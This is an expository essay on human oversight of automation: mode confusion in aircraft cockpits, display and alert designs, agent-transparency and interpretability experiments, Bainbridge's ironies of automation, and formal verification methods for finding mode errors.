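On a Boeing 777, it can take five steps to find out whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. The pilot reads the autothrottle label, works out whether that mode controls speed, reads the pitch label if it doesn't, interprets that label too, and checks that the autopilot is engaged. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler display at Cranfield University. A green border appears around the airspeed, altitude or heading while the automation is controlling it.

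Twenty participants, with 40 to 11,000 hours of flight experience, watched a recorded approach to Gatwick with each display. They called out changes in speed, altitude and the mode labels.

| Average per participant | Usual display | Green borders |
|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Number of fixations (pauses of the eye) | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| Rating of mental demand | 58.3 | 50.8 |
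| Rating of own performance | 61.3 | 76.8 |

Only the first row measures whether participants noticed the changes. The recording contained six label changes, so the averages correspond to about 58 and 80 percent if the researchers counted each label separately. Fixations were also about 17 percent shorter with the borders, which may mean that participants understood the display faster. But participants only had to report that a label had changed, not explain what the aircraft would do, so the experiment can't show that the borders would reduce mode errors.

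The evidence for other new layouts is more indirect. In *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues (2016) moved the annunciator up to the panel where pilots select modes and tested it in a 747 simulator with 19 pilots and engineers. They inferred better awareness and lower workload from shorter fixations and smaller pupils, but neither measure shows whether a pilot noticed a mode change. Aviation Today describes a survey in which pilots clearly preferred small pictures of the aircraft and its path to the usual labels, but they judged still images while not flying.

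### Let the display follow the pilot's eyes

A display that responds to gaze can save its signals for information the pilot hasn't looked at. Schwerd and Schulte, in *Situation Awareness Adaptive Alerting in an Aircraft Cockpit*, built a system that compared each current value with the value on display when the pilot last looked at it:

deviation = 1 − e^(−|difference| / c)

The constant c, which sets how large a difference matters, was 30 knots for airspeed. A computer-generated voice said "speed" if the deviation stayed above 0.6 for two seconds. If a pilot last looked when the speed was 137 knots, the deviation at 120 knots is 0.43, too low to trigger the alert, but at 103 knots it is 0.68, and the alert sounds if it stays above 0.6 for two seconds.

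Ten pilots flew a simulated jet for half an hour without the alerts and then for half an hour with them. With the alerts, they looked at an unexpected change of speed after 1.09 seconds on average instead of 1.25, and at a new message after 3.2 seconds instead of 7.9. They also held their speed more accurately. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because they always flew with the alerts second. Their errors in following the route rose, though not significantly. Pilots lost trust in the system after it alerted them about values that were within limits.

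*Improving Pilot Situational Awareness Using a Gaze-Based Assisted Adaptive Interface* (Michanetzi, Fotopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that put a white halo around any symbol on a moving map that the participant hadn't looked at by the time it reached the middle of the screen. The 34 participants, mostly students, flew two five-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They spotted a similar total number of symbols with and without the halos. Half of them spotted more with the halos, 38.9 percent spotted more without them and the rest did equally well, although those percentages fit a group of 36 better than one of 34. Most participants said the halos made the task easier, but the system often highlighted symbols they had already seen.

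Both systems treat looking at information as evidence that the person has taken it in. In the 747 study, nine pilots looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing about it, yet a gaze-responsive display would have counted them as informed.

### Stop the operator, or ask for agreement

A forcing function prevents an action from continuing until the operator corrects a problem. For example, many cars with automatic transmissions won't shift out of "park" until the driver presses the brake. More elaborate versions could explain the mistake or help the user turn an intention into a permitted action. Sarter and Woods object that this works only if the system allows just one correct action for each intention or can infer what the operator wants. The car meets the first condition, but an autopilot usually doesn't, because a pilot may have a good reason to select almost any mode. A system that can't infer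 those reasons would have to keep interrupting the pilot.

They also discuss "management by consent", in which every member of the team, including the machine, must agree to an instruction before it takes effect. This would help everyone remember what the automation had been told to do. But they object that automation should reduce the crew's work, and checking every input would add to it.

That objection is much weaker for a few rare and important changes. The normal steering mode on *John S. McCain* required this kind of consent for a transfer, but the backup mode did not. Crews transfer steering much less often than they turn the wheel, so having to agree to each transfer would add little work.

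### Remove modes that pilots don't need

Each mode a designer removes is one fewer to label, monitor and teach. Hutchins found that the manual for the MD-88 airliner listed four ways to climb, involving eleven combinations of modes. Some airlines had already simplified matters themselves. United did not teach vertical navigation at its training centre, and Southwest put metal covers over two of the mode switches on its 737s to stop crews from using them.

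Sarter and Woods recommend fewer, simpler modes but see why manufacturers resist. Customers want different features, and the most precise or efficient way to fly varies with the circumstances. The metal covers over switches suggest that some customers were paying for features they thought weren't worth the trouble. But covering a switch doesn't change the underlying rules, so the pilot still has to understand any mode transitions that can happen without it.

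A more radical approach is to redesign how pilots give instructions. *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, describes a NASA system that pilots control with only a stick and throttle. The design avoids the usual division between flying by hand, using the autopilot and programming the flight management system.

### Too many alarms

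Making every change conspicuous would create more false alarms. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 percent of these cases but also goes off on 1 percent of safe flights. In 100,000 flights there will be 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so a crew hearing the alarm has only a 9 percent chance of being in danger. With ten such independent alarms, almost one safe flight in ten would have at least one false alarm. Pilots who stop responding promptly to such alarms are reacting sensibly to their experience, but they will also be slow to respond to a real emergency.

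Even a correct alarm can disrupt an operator's other work. Sarter describes an experiment by Daniel McFarlane in which people who had to respond to interruptions at once dealt with them promptly, but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing. When they could choose when to respond, they were more accurate on continuous tasks but might take too long to deal with the interruption. An immediate alarm is therefore better suited to warning that an aircraft is approaching the ground than to reporting a routine change to a climb mode.

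Norman wanted feedback that was continual but unobtrusive, like a colleague's remarks. Drawing on David Woods's work, Sarter says people should be able to pick up such a signal while doing something else, and judge roughly how important it is without turning to look at it. A "likelihood alarm", for instance, distinguishes a possible failure from a probable or certain one, which helps a busy operator decide whether to interrupt another task.

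Unobtrusive signals are easy to miss. In the fuel-leak incident, the turning control wheel gave the continual feedback Norman wanted, but the crew still missed it at first. A signal that grows stronger as the margin shrinks is probably a better compromise. For example, a bar could show the autopilot's effort throughout the flight, change colour at 60 percent and add a sound at 85 percent. The designer would have to base those thresholds on records of ordinary flights, including flights in rough weather, when an autopilot may work hard even though nothing is wrong.

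### Why cockpits changed little

In *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion*, Mumaw (2021) writes that researchers had known about the flaws of these interfaces for more than three decades. A handful of redesigns had reduced or removed pilots' confusion, yet the newest airliners still had much the same interfaces, which he blames on economics.

Pilots need a qualification, called a type rating, for each type of large aircraft they fly. Manufacturers try to keep a new model similar enough to the old one for the same rating to cover both, so that airlines can move pilots between them. A new mode display could make the models too different to share a rating. It could also delay the regulator's approval of the aircraft, and airlines would have to pay to retrain their crews. A manufacturer would face these drawbacks immediately and with certainty, while the benefit would be preventing an accident,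 perhaps years later and involving another company's passengers.

Mumaw's alternative is an "interpreter" display, an extra screen that airlines could fit to existing aircraft. It would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. The old controls and labels would stay, which should avoid some of the obstacles to a full redesign. NASA funded the initial evaluation, with help from the University of Iowa. Pilots who already neglect the mode labels would have one more display to check, though they might look at a clear picture of the flight path more often than at a row of abbreviations.

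### Redesigning "HOLD"

The HOLD label in the Asiana cockpit is an example. Suppose a 777 is on approach with a target speed of 137 knots. The autothrottle is in HOLD, the engines are at idle, and the airspeed is 120 knots and falling by one knot per second.

Before changing the label, the designer should ask whether the mode has to work this way. Leaving the levers where the pilot puts them can be useful, but it is less clear why this should also disable the low-speed protection. Keeping it active would do more for safety than any label, but it would mean changing the autothrottle itself and might be difficult to certify. Suppose the designer can change only the display.

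"SPEED MANUAL" replaces "HOLD" because the pilot needs to know who or what is controlling the speed. The new label goes beside the airspeed, which pilots check far more often than the annunciator. When the autothrottle stops controlling the speed, the green border turns amber. It would vanish in the Cranfield design, but Sarter and Woods found that pilots could take minutes to notice missing symbols.

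The display next shows the target speed of 137, the measured speed of 120 and an arrow pointing to 110, the speed the aircraft will reach in ten seconds if nothing changes. Beside them it shows the engines' measured thrust as "IDLE", so the pilot can see that nothing is correcting the loss of speed. Another line reads "LOW-SPEED PROTECTION OFF", because the pilot may believe this protection is armed and be relying on it. If the airspeed sensors disagree, the display removes the arrow and marks the speed as unreliable.

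A switch to manual speed control should also have its own signal. The pilot feels a short vibration on the wrist when the switch happens during an approach, but not during takeoff, when pilots expect the autothrottle to release the levers. If the speed falls well below the target after the switch while the engines stay at idle, a voice calls "speed". A pilot who wonders what happened can open a short history, which reads "autopilot disconnected, levers moved to idle, speed control off".

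The display looks clear to someone who already understands the problem, so experimenters should test it in a simulator with pilots who haven't heard the explanation, pausing the flight to ask them what the speed will do next. They should also run many ordinary approaches to count how often the vibration and the voice go off when nothing is wrong.

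## Does showing more of a system's state improve performance?

The redesigned HOLD display gave the pilot more information than the old label, on the assumption that more would help. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people the same task and the same automated help while varying what they call transparency, which is how much the system shows of its state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty. Many of the experiments use a software agent, a program that can work for some time without human intervention. The agent recommends a plan, and a person accepts or rejects it.

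### A model of what to show

Much of this work follows a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. The model builds on an older theory of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding how it affects one's goals and predicting what will happen next. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research organisation, explains how Chen's model turns these into three levels of information about an agent. In the examples below, the agent recommends where to send a drone.

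| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | Send the drone to search the harbour |
| 2 | Its reasons | The drone is the fastest vehicle available |
| 3 | Its predictions and how uncertain they are | Arrival in six minutes, but fog may cause a delay |

These levels address nearly the same things as the questions Wiener heard from airline pilots. An operator with all three levels of information should be better able to judge when to step in. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome, but Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

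### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked participants to direct a group of unmanned vehicles on military missions. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants also received messages with outside information, such as the commander's intentions, which made the agent's first choice wrong in three of the eight missions.

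Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in text and in a wheel-shaped diagram with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty by making some wedges see-through and adding notes, for example that the effect of fog on speed was uncertain.

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions overall |
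|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara's account of the results. The last column combines them, weighted for the five right and three wrong recommendations in each set of eight. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been correct 62.5 percent of the time, only slightly less often than people with the basic display.

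With the fuller displays, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Showing the reasons helped about equally with right and wrong plans. Adding uncertainty helped participants reject wrong plans but made almost no difference to right ones. A likely explanation is that participants had information the agent had not used, and the display let them see what was missing from its reasoning.

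The experiment favoured transparency in two ways. The supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading lamp. The agent was also wrong so often that participants had good reason to check every plan.

Suppose instead that the agent were wrong once in 100 missions, and that operators with the fullest display accepted and rejected plans at the same rates as before. They would decide correctly about 89 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for an operator who accepted every plan without looking. Checking would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong plan did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Real operators would probably reject fewer plans, but they would also have much less reason to study the display.

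### Trust, workload and speed

Bhaskara found five studies, including this one, that had compared several levels of transparency. Their results differ depending on what the researchers measured.

Another of the five, by Wright and colleagues, also measured how often people accepted bad advice. Participants guided a convoy while an agent sometimes recommended a change of route. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed how old that information was. Age is relevant because fog can clear in an hour, but participants had to decide for themselves how much to rely on an older report. According to Bhaskara, the researchers thought showing the age had made the situation more ambiguous.

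Selkowitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's awareness of what an agent was doing. They paused a simulation and questioned participants about a robot. Showing the robot's predicted outcomes improved answers about its reasoning and what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores were no longer reliably better than with less information. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015) describes a related experiment on supervising a robot, in which extra information did not improve situation awareness but did help participants calibrate their trust.

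Trust is hard to interpret because more of it is desirable only when the system deserves it. Mercado's participants trusted the agent's decisions more with the fullest display than with the basic one, but they also rejected more of its bad plans, as people with well-calibrated trust should. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency, but adding information about uncertainty to the display did not raise it further.

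The results for workload are more consistent. Participants rated their workload in three of Bhaskara's five studies, and none of the three found that transparency changed it. Mercado's participants took no longer to decide with the fuller displays, and neither did Wright's convoy guides. In an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues on planning routes for soldiers, however, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when they had more information.

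Showing the agent's reasons therefore has the best support, mainly because it helped people reject bad advice. The evidence for adding information about uncertainty is weaker, since it helped in Mercado's experiment but not reliably in the others. These studies also can't show which piece of information was responsible for an effect, because each fuller display contained everything in the simpler ones, and different researchers added different things at the top level.

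### When seeing the workings made people worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a stricter test, with 3,800 people across four experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone in the main groups saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated each price, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

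Participants who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model with its workings hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their results, because it was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The final one, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model did not adjust for this unusual layout and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings corrected this overestimate less than people who could not. A second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

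This effect was clearest for the invented apartment. For the slightly less unusual one, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates were about equally close to the model's prediction. An unplanned analysis did find that seeing the model's workings made people's final estimates for that apartment less accurate.

Seeing the model's workings seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this explanation in their fourth experiment by adding a note that flagged unusual apartments. Without the note, people who saw the workings again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the note, the difference essentially disappeared.

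The third experiment also supports this. Participants estimated every price themselves before learning that there was a model, and those who later saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. They may have noticed the extra bathrooms before the model's details could distract them. This experiment also had a shorter practice session and showed the apartments in random order, so the improvement can't be attributed to the early estimates alone.

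These results can be reconciled with Mercado's if showing a system's workings helps most when people know what to look for in them. Mercado's participants saw reasons for a particular plan, had a second plan to compare with it, and received a wrong recommendation every few missions. The people pricing apartments saw the arithmetic behind every prediction, and in the first two experiments both of the unusual apartments came at the end.

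Participants' reported trust was also a poor guide to their behavior. In the first experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in the clear two-fact model than in the eight-fact black box, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

### Bainbridge's objection

In all of these experiments, people looked at the display because using it was their task. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) doubts that operators of a reliable system would keep looking. She argues that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with the tasks that could not be automated, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and that automation makes people worse at both.

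Bainbridge bases her argument about monitoring on laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. She says these studies show that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Mumaw and Billman, writing more recently, say vigilance declines within 15 minutes. Bainbridge calls longer monitoring "impossible", which may be too strong, since a decline is not a complete failure. But an aircraft crossing the Pacific or a power station running normally needs watching for many hours.

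Adding information to a screen does not ensure that operators notice a failure. Bainbridge considers a display that shows the correct value for each stage of a process, so that the operator can compare it with the actual value. She objects that operators won't watch the screen if the automation almost never fails. If the computer can calculate the correct values, it might as well make the comparison itself and sound an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

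Even an attentive operator may be unable to check a computer's decisions. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't check each decision in time and can only consider whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designer automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it may not be good enough to check them either. Bainbridge concludes that a computer whose decisions people must check has to work at a speed and by methods they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

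Operators must also take over from the automation, and Bainbridge thinks they do this less well because physical skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only been monitoring may overshoot and correct repeatedly. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the process or from clumsy control.

Knowledge of how the process works also fades, since people remember best what they use often. She worried that the operators of her day relied on skills they had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would never have those skills.

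The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing recently. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over in ten seconds doesn't have time to do this.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge recommends that operators practice, either by controlling the process by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. This leads to what may be her best-known irony, that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least experience handling problems.

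Bainbridge speculates that a very good display might add to the problem. People remember information better when they have had to think about it, so she questions how much operators will learn about a process from a display that makes everything obvious. Mercado and Poursabzi-Sangdeh tested people while the information was in front of them, so their results can't show what participants would have understood without it.

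Later writers have mostly agreed that the problem persists. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing the ironies. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the idea to the remedies of human factors itself, including better design and training. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse, as showing the workings did for people pricing the strangest apartment.

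Evidence is less consistent for partly automated cars, which steer while the driver must keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes studies with conflicting results on whether such automation changes drivers' workload. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more often, as Bainbridge would expect.

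### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If Bainbridge is right, people should do worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the main meta-analysis testing this, in which Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 studies.

The meta-analysis divides automated help into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, for example, a system might call attention to a symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver the drug through a pump. A system counts as more automated if it covers a later stage or does more of the work within a stage.

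For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and calculated how closely this order matched the order of the results. A correlation of +1 means the score rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no trend.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
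| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved performance while the automation was working but worsened it when the automation stopped. The workload result was borderline, and individual studies found opposite effects. Because the method uses only rankings, it shows the direction of an effect but not its size, such as how many seconds more automation added to a recovery.

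The trade-off looked much stronger in six studies comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose the action. The correlation for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure seems to rest on only two of the six studies, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The result is a reason to keep people involved in choosing actions, but it is not a precise estimate of the benefit.

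Fourteen of the 18 studies used students who had learned the task for the experiment. They had no long-held skill to lose, so they probably performed worse after a breakdown because they hadn't kept track of the process. This supports Bainbridge's point about recent knowledge, but the student studies can't test her claim that skills fade over months or years.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 studies were reasonably chosen but doubt that results like these can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. Wickens, who had worked on the meta-analysis, defends the idea of a trade-off in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) and argues that refining the idea can answer some of the doubts about its usefulness to designers. The dispute matters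 more for attempts to calculate the right amount of automation for a particular control room than for the general warning, which fits what happened to the China Airlines 747.

### Feedback that gets the operator's attention

Norman answered complaints about overautomation by arguing that the automation gave too little feedback. The vigilance evidence is a serious problem for that argument if operators have to keep watching the feedback, but less of one if the feedback attracts their attention when something changes.

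The note about unusual apartments is direct evidence that this can work, as are the vibrating wrist devices that helped pilots notice nearly all mode changes. Neither required people to watch a screen for a rare event.

Bainbridge accepts much of this. She wants alarms for unlikely events that operators must notice quickly. Like Norman, she warns that automation can hide a growing failure, so she recommends that automatic systems also monitor the process for unusual changes. She also writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

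Such a warning depends on the automation detecting that something is wrong, and Norman conceded that in 1989 nobody knew how to make it detect unforeseen faults. Even an immediate warning that the autopilot has reached its limit doesn't restore the skill the pilot then needs to fly the aircraft.

Automation can avoid the second problem in some cases by putting the process into a safe state. Bainbridge suggests automatic shutdown when it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight can't shut down. For failures that leave only a few seconds to respond, she wants a reliable automatic response. If that isn't possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the plant shouldn't be built.

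### What happens when automation fails without warning?

These positions make different predictions about an operator whose automation has worked perfectly for hours and then fails without an alarm.

| View | Will the operator notice? | Will the operator recover well? |
|---|---|---|
| A fuller display is enough | Sooner than with a basic display, even after hours without a fault | Better, because the display explains the situation |
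| Bainbridge | The fuller display will help less as time passes, because the operator stops looking at it | Poorly without recent practice, even after noticing |
| Feedback should direct attention | Quickly, if the system can detect that something is unusual | Better for having more time, but still limited by skill |

Mercado's experiment does not test these predictions, because the agent was wrong in three of the eight missions. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 experienced ship navigators to interpret what an automated collision-avoidance system displayed. This task can test whether navigators understand the information when they look at it, but not whether they would look after four quiet hours on the bridge.

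The apartment experiments come closer in one respect, since the model's worst mistake came last and without warning. But participants had to give an estimate for every apartment, so they never spent long just watching, and they did not have to take control.

The meta-analysis covers the point at which operators take over from automation that has broken down. It also tested whether clearer displays of the automation reduced the effect of a breakdown, and found no evidence that they did. It did not conclude that displays make no difference, because there were too few studies to detect an effect. A complete breakdown is also easier to notice than an autothrottle that quietly stops controlling the speed.

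A direct test would give some operators a basic display, some a fuller one and some a signal that draws attention to unusual behaviour. Half of each group would have practised manual control recently. All would supervise reliable automation for several hours before a single unexpected failure. The experimenters would separately record how long each operator took to notice the failure and how well they controlled the process afterwards.

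In such an experiment, each operator can be surprised only once, so each person would spend hours in a simulator to supply one useful observation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement from 50 to 80 percent of operators noticing the failure, the experimenters would need about 40 people for each display. Mercado's experiment gave each participant three wrong recommendations in every set of eight missions, so it collected more observations in less time, but it left out the long quiet period that Bainbridge was worried about.

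## How can missing feedback be found before a system is used?

Many mode problems follow from the rules of a design, so someone who has those rules can look for the problems without testing any pilots. This is useful because experiments with people are slow, and even simulator flights cover only a small fraction of the ways a pilot and an autopilot can interact. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu review attempts to find mode problems with formal verification, which checks a design by mathematical proof or exhaustive search.

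### Running two models side by side

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a method that compares a machine with what its user believes about it. The analyst first describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another, then describes the user's beliefs in the same way. The second description is usually simpler, because the user doesn't need to know everything that happens inside the machine. Its state can change only in response to events the user knows about, such as pressing a button or seeing a lamp light up.

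The analyst starts both models in matching states, applies the same events to each and looks for disagreement. There are three kinds:

| Problem | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error state | The user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another | The driver thinks the cruise control is holding the speed, but it is on standby |
| Blocking state | The user can trigger a mode change that is missing from the user's model | The driver thinks "+" does nothing on standby, but it makes the car accelerate to the stored speed |
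| Augmenting state | The user's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make | The driver thinks "set" works at any speed, but it has no effect below 40 km/h |

### Tracing a cruise control

Consider an invented cruise control with two states, Holding and Standby. Holding keeps the stored speed, and Standby leaves the throttle to the driver. The dashboard has one cruise-control lamp, which is lit in both states. The machine follows three rules, and no other event changes its state:

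| Present state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | Driver presses "set" at 40 km/h or more | Holding |
| Holding | Driver brakes | Standby |
| Holding | Speed falls below 40 km/h | Standby |

The driver knows that "set" starts the cruise control and that braking suspends it, but doesn't know about the 40 km/h limit. While towing a heavy caravan at 100 km/h, the driver comes to a steep hill, and the car slows to below 40 even at full throttle. Once over the top, the driver accelerates back to 100 and releases the pedal.

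| Event | Machine | Driver's belief | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver sets 100 km/h | Holding | Holding | Lit |
| Hill slows the car to 45 km/h | Holding | Holding | Lit |
| Speed falls below 40 km/h | **Standby** | **Holding** | Lit |
| Driver accelerates to 100 km/h | Standby | Holding | Lit |
| Driver releases the pedal, and the car slows | Standby | Holding | Lit |

The error state begins in the third row, when the machine drops to Standby while the driver still believes it is in Holding. The driver finds out only two events later. Pressing the accelerator in between doesn't reveal the mismatch, because it speeds the car up in either state.

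Suppose the designer replaces the single lamp with a green one for Holding and an amber one for Standby. The driver's model gains a rule that the amber lamp means Standby, and the last three rows change:

| Event | Machine | Driver's belief | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed falls below 40 km/h | Standby | Standby | Amber |
| Driver accelerates to 100 km/h | Standby | Standby | Amber |
| Driver presses "set", then releases the pedal | Holding | Holding | Green |

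The analyst has to check every sequence of events, because correcting one trace doesn't prove that the error state has gone. With two machine states and two possible beliefs, there are only four combinations. If the driver reads the lamps, every event that starts with the belief matching the state also ends with them matching, so the two mismatched combinations can never occur. With a single lamp, the fall below 40 km/h leads directly to a mismatch.

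With the new lamps, the design still has an augmenting state. A driver who presses "set" at 30 km/h expects the cruise control to start, but nothing happens. The amber lamp shows that the cruise control is still in Standby, and a message reading "available above 40 km/h" would also show why.

### When knowing the rules is not enough

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997), an earlier version of this work, analyses a similar experience Degani had in his own car. One rainy night, he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour because traffic was slow. When traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged, and nothing in the car indicated that it was. He released the pedal, planning to coast down the ramp and take the bend at the end slowly. Just below 40,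 the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

Andre and Degani compare two states of the cruise control. In one, it is switched on but not engaged, so the car keeps slowing after the driver releases the accelerator. In the other, it is engaged and the driver is overriding it, so the car slows only to the stored speed. The controls look the same in both states. A driver who knew every rule of the system but had forgotten what happened over the last few miles could not predict what the car would do.

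Andre and Degani assumed a driver with no memory because they think the display should make remembering unnecessary. This standard is sensible for a setting made ten miles ago, though strict for one made ten seconds ago. The result is also unusually reliable because it doesn't depend on a guess about what drivers believe. If two states look identical and the same action has different results in each, even a perfectly informed driver can be surprised by what happens.

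### Rushby's search of an autopilot

In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) had a computer do the search. His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, the autopilot function that would stop the climb there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot changed by itself to a mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This put the autopilot into vertical speed mode with no altitude limit.

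The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet and levelled off at about 5,500. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said, but it had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign was that the word "ALT" disappeared from a small window, which nobody could have read and understood in a tenth of a second.

Rushby's model of the autopilot had four vertical modes and a yes-or-no value for whether altitude capture was armed. He reduced the pilot's beliefs to another yes-or-no value for whether the pilot expected the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Together these gave 16 combinations (4 × 2 × 2). In the pilot's simple model, once the capture is armed, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. Rushby then used a program called Murφ to try every possible sequence of events. In 0.24 seconds it found the sequence that had surprised the captain, in which the pilot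 arms the capture, the aircraft approaches the altitude and the pilot selects vertical speed.

Rushby knew about this problem before he started, so finding it is only modest evidence for the method. The result of his attempt to repair the design is more persuasive. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the original incident, had analysed the problem by hand and proposed leaving the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change, Murφ found a new disagreement, in which selecting altitude hold during the climb would cancel the capture without the pilot expecting it. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have other effects, but they had not reported this one.

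Rushby changed that rule, and the program found a third problem. If the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, the pilot would expect the level-off to be cancelled, but the aircraft would continue it. Rushby then made the button inactive during the level-off, and the program found no disagreement in any of the seven combinations the system could reach.

He also used the method to test a display. He first added an event in which the pilot's belief flips to the wrong value, as if the pilot had misremembered, and this produced many errors. He then added a light that showed whether the capture was armed and had the pilot check it before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action, even with the memory lapses.

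To keep the model small, Rushby left out the aircraft's actual altitude and recorded only two events, getting near the selected altitude and reaching it. His model allowed the aircraft to reach an altitude before getting near it. This errs on the safe side because if a model that allows impossible sequences contains no disagreement, a more realistic one won't either, although the analyst may have to discard some false alarms. Rushby said he had no idea whether his rules matched the real MD-88, so his results demonstrate the method but are not a safety assessment of that aircraft.

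### Proving a claim in order to see it fail

Rockwell Collins, which makes aircraft electronics, and NASA's Langley Research Center applied similar methods to a larger system. They modeled the part of a business jet's flight guidance system that decides which modes are active. The model combined features of several real systems but did not describe any aircraft in service. Miller and Potts (1999) explain in *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* that the team also connected a working version of the model to a simulated flight deck, so that pilots and engineers could press the buttons and discuss what happened.

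The mathematical part used a theorem prover, a program that helps to construct and check proofs. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues tried to prove a claim they knew was false, that the mode never changes without crew input. The proof failed at each exception, so the failed steps listed the mode changes the crew had not commanded. For example, if the aircraft exceeded its speed limit while the flight director, a display that guides the pilots' steering, was off, the system turned the display on and selected two new modes. The team used the same method to find crew inputs that had no effect on the mode, by trying to prove that every input changed it.

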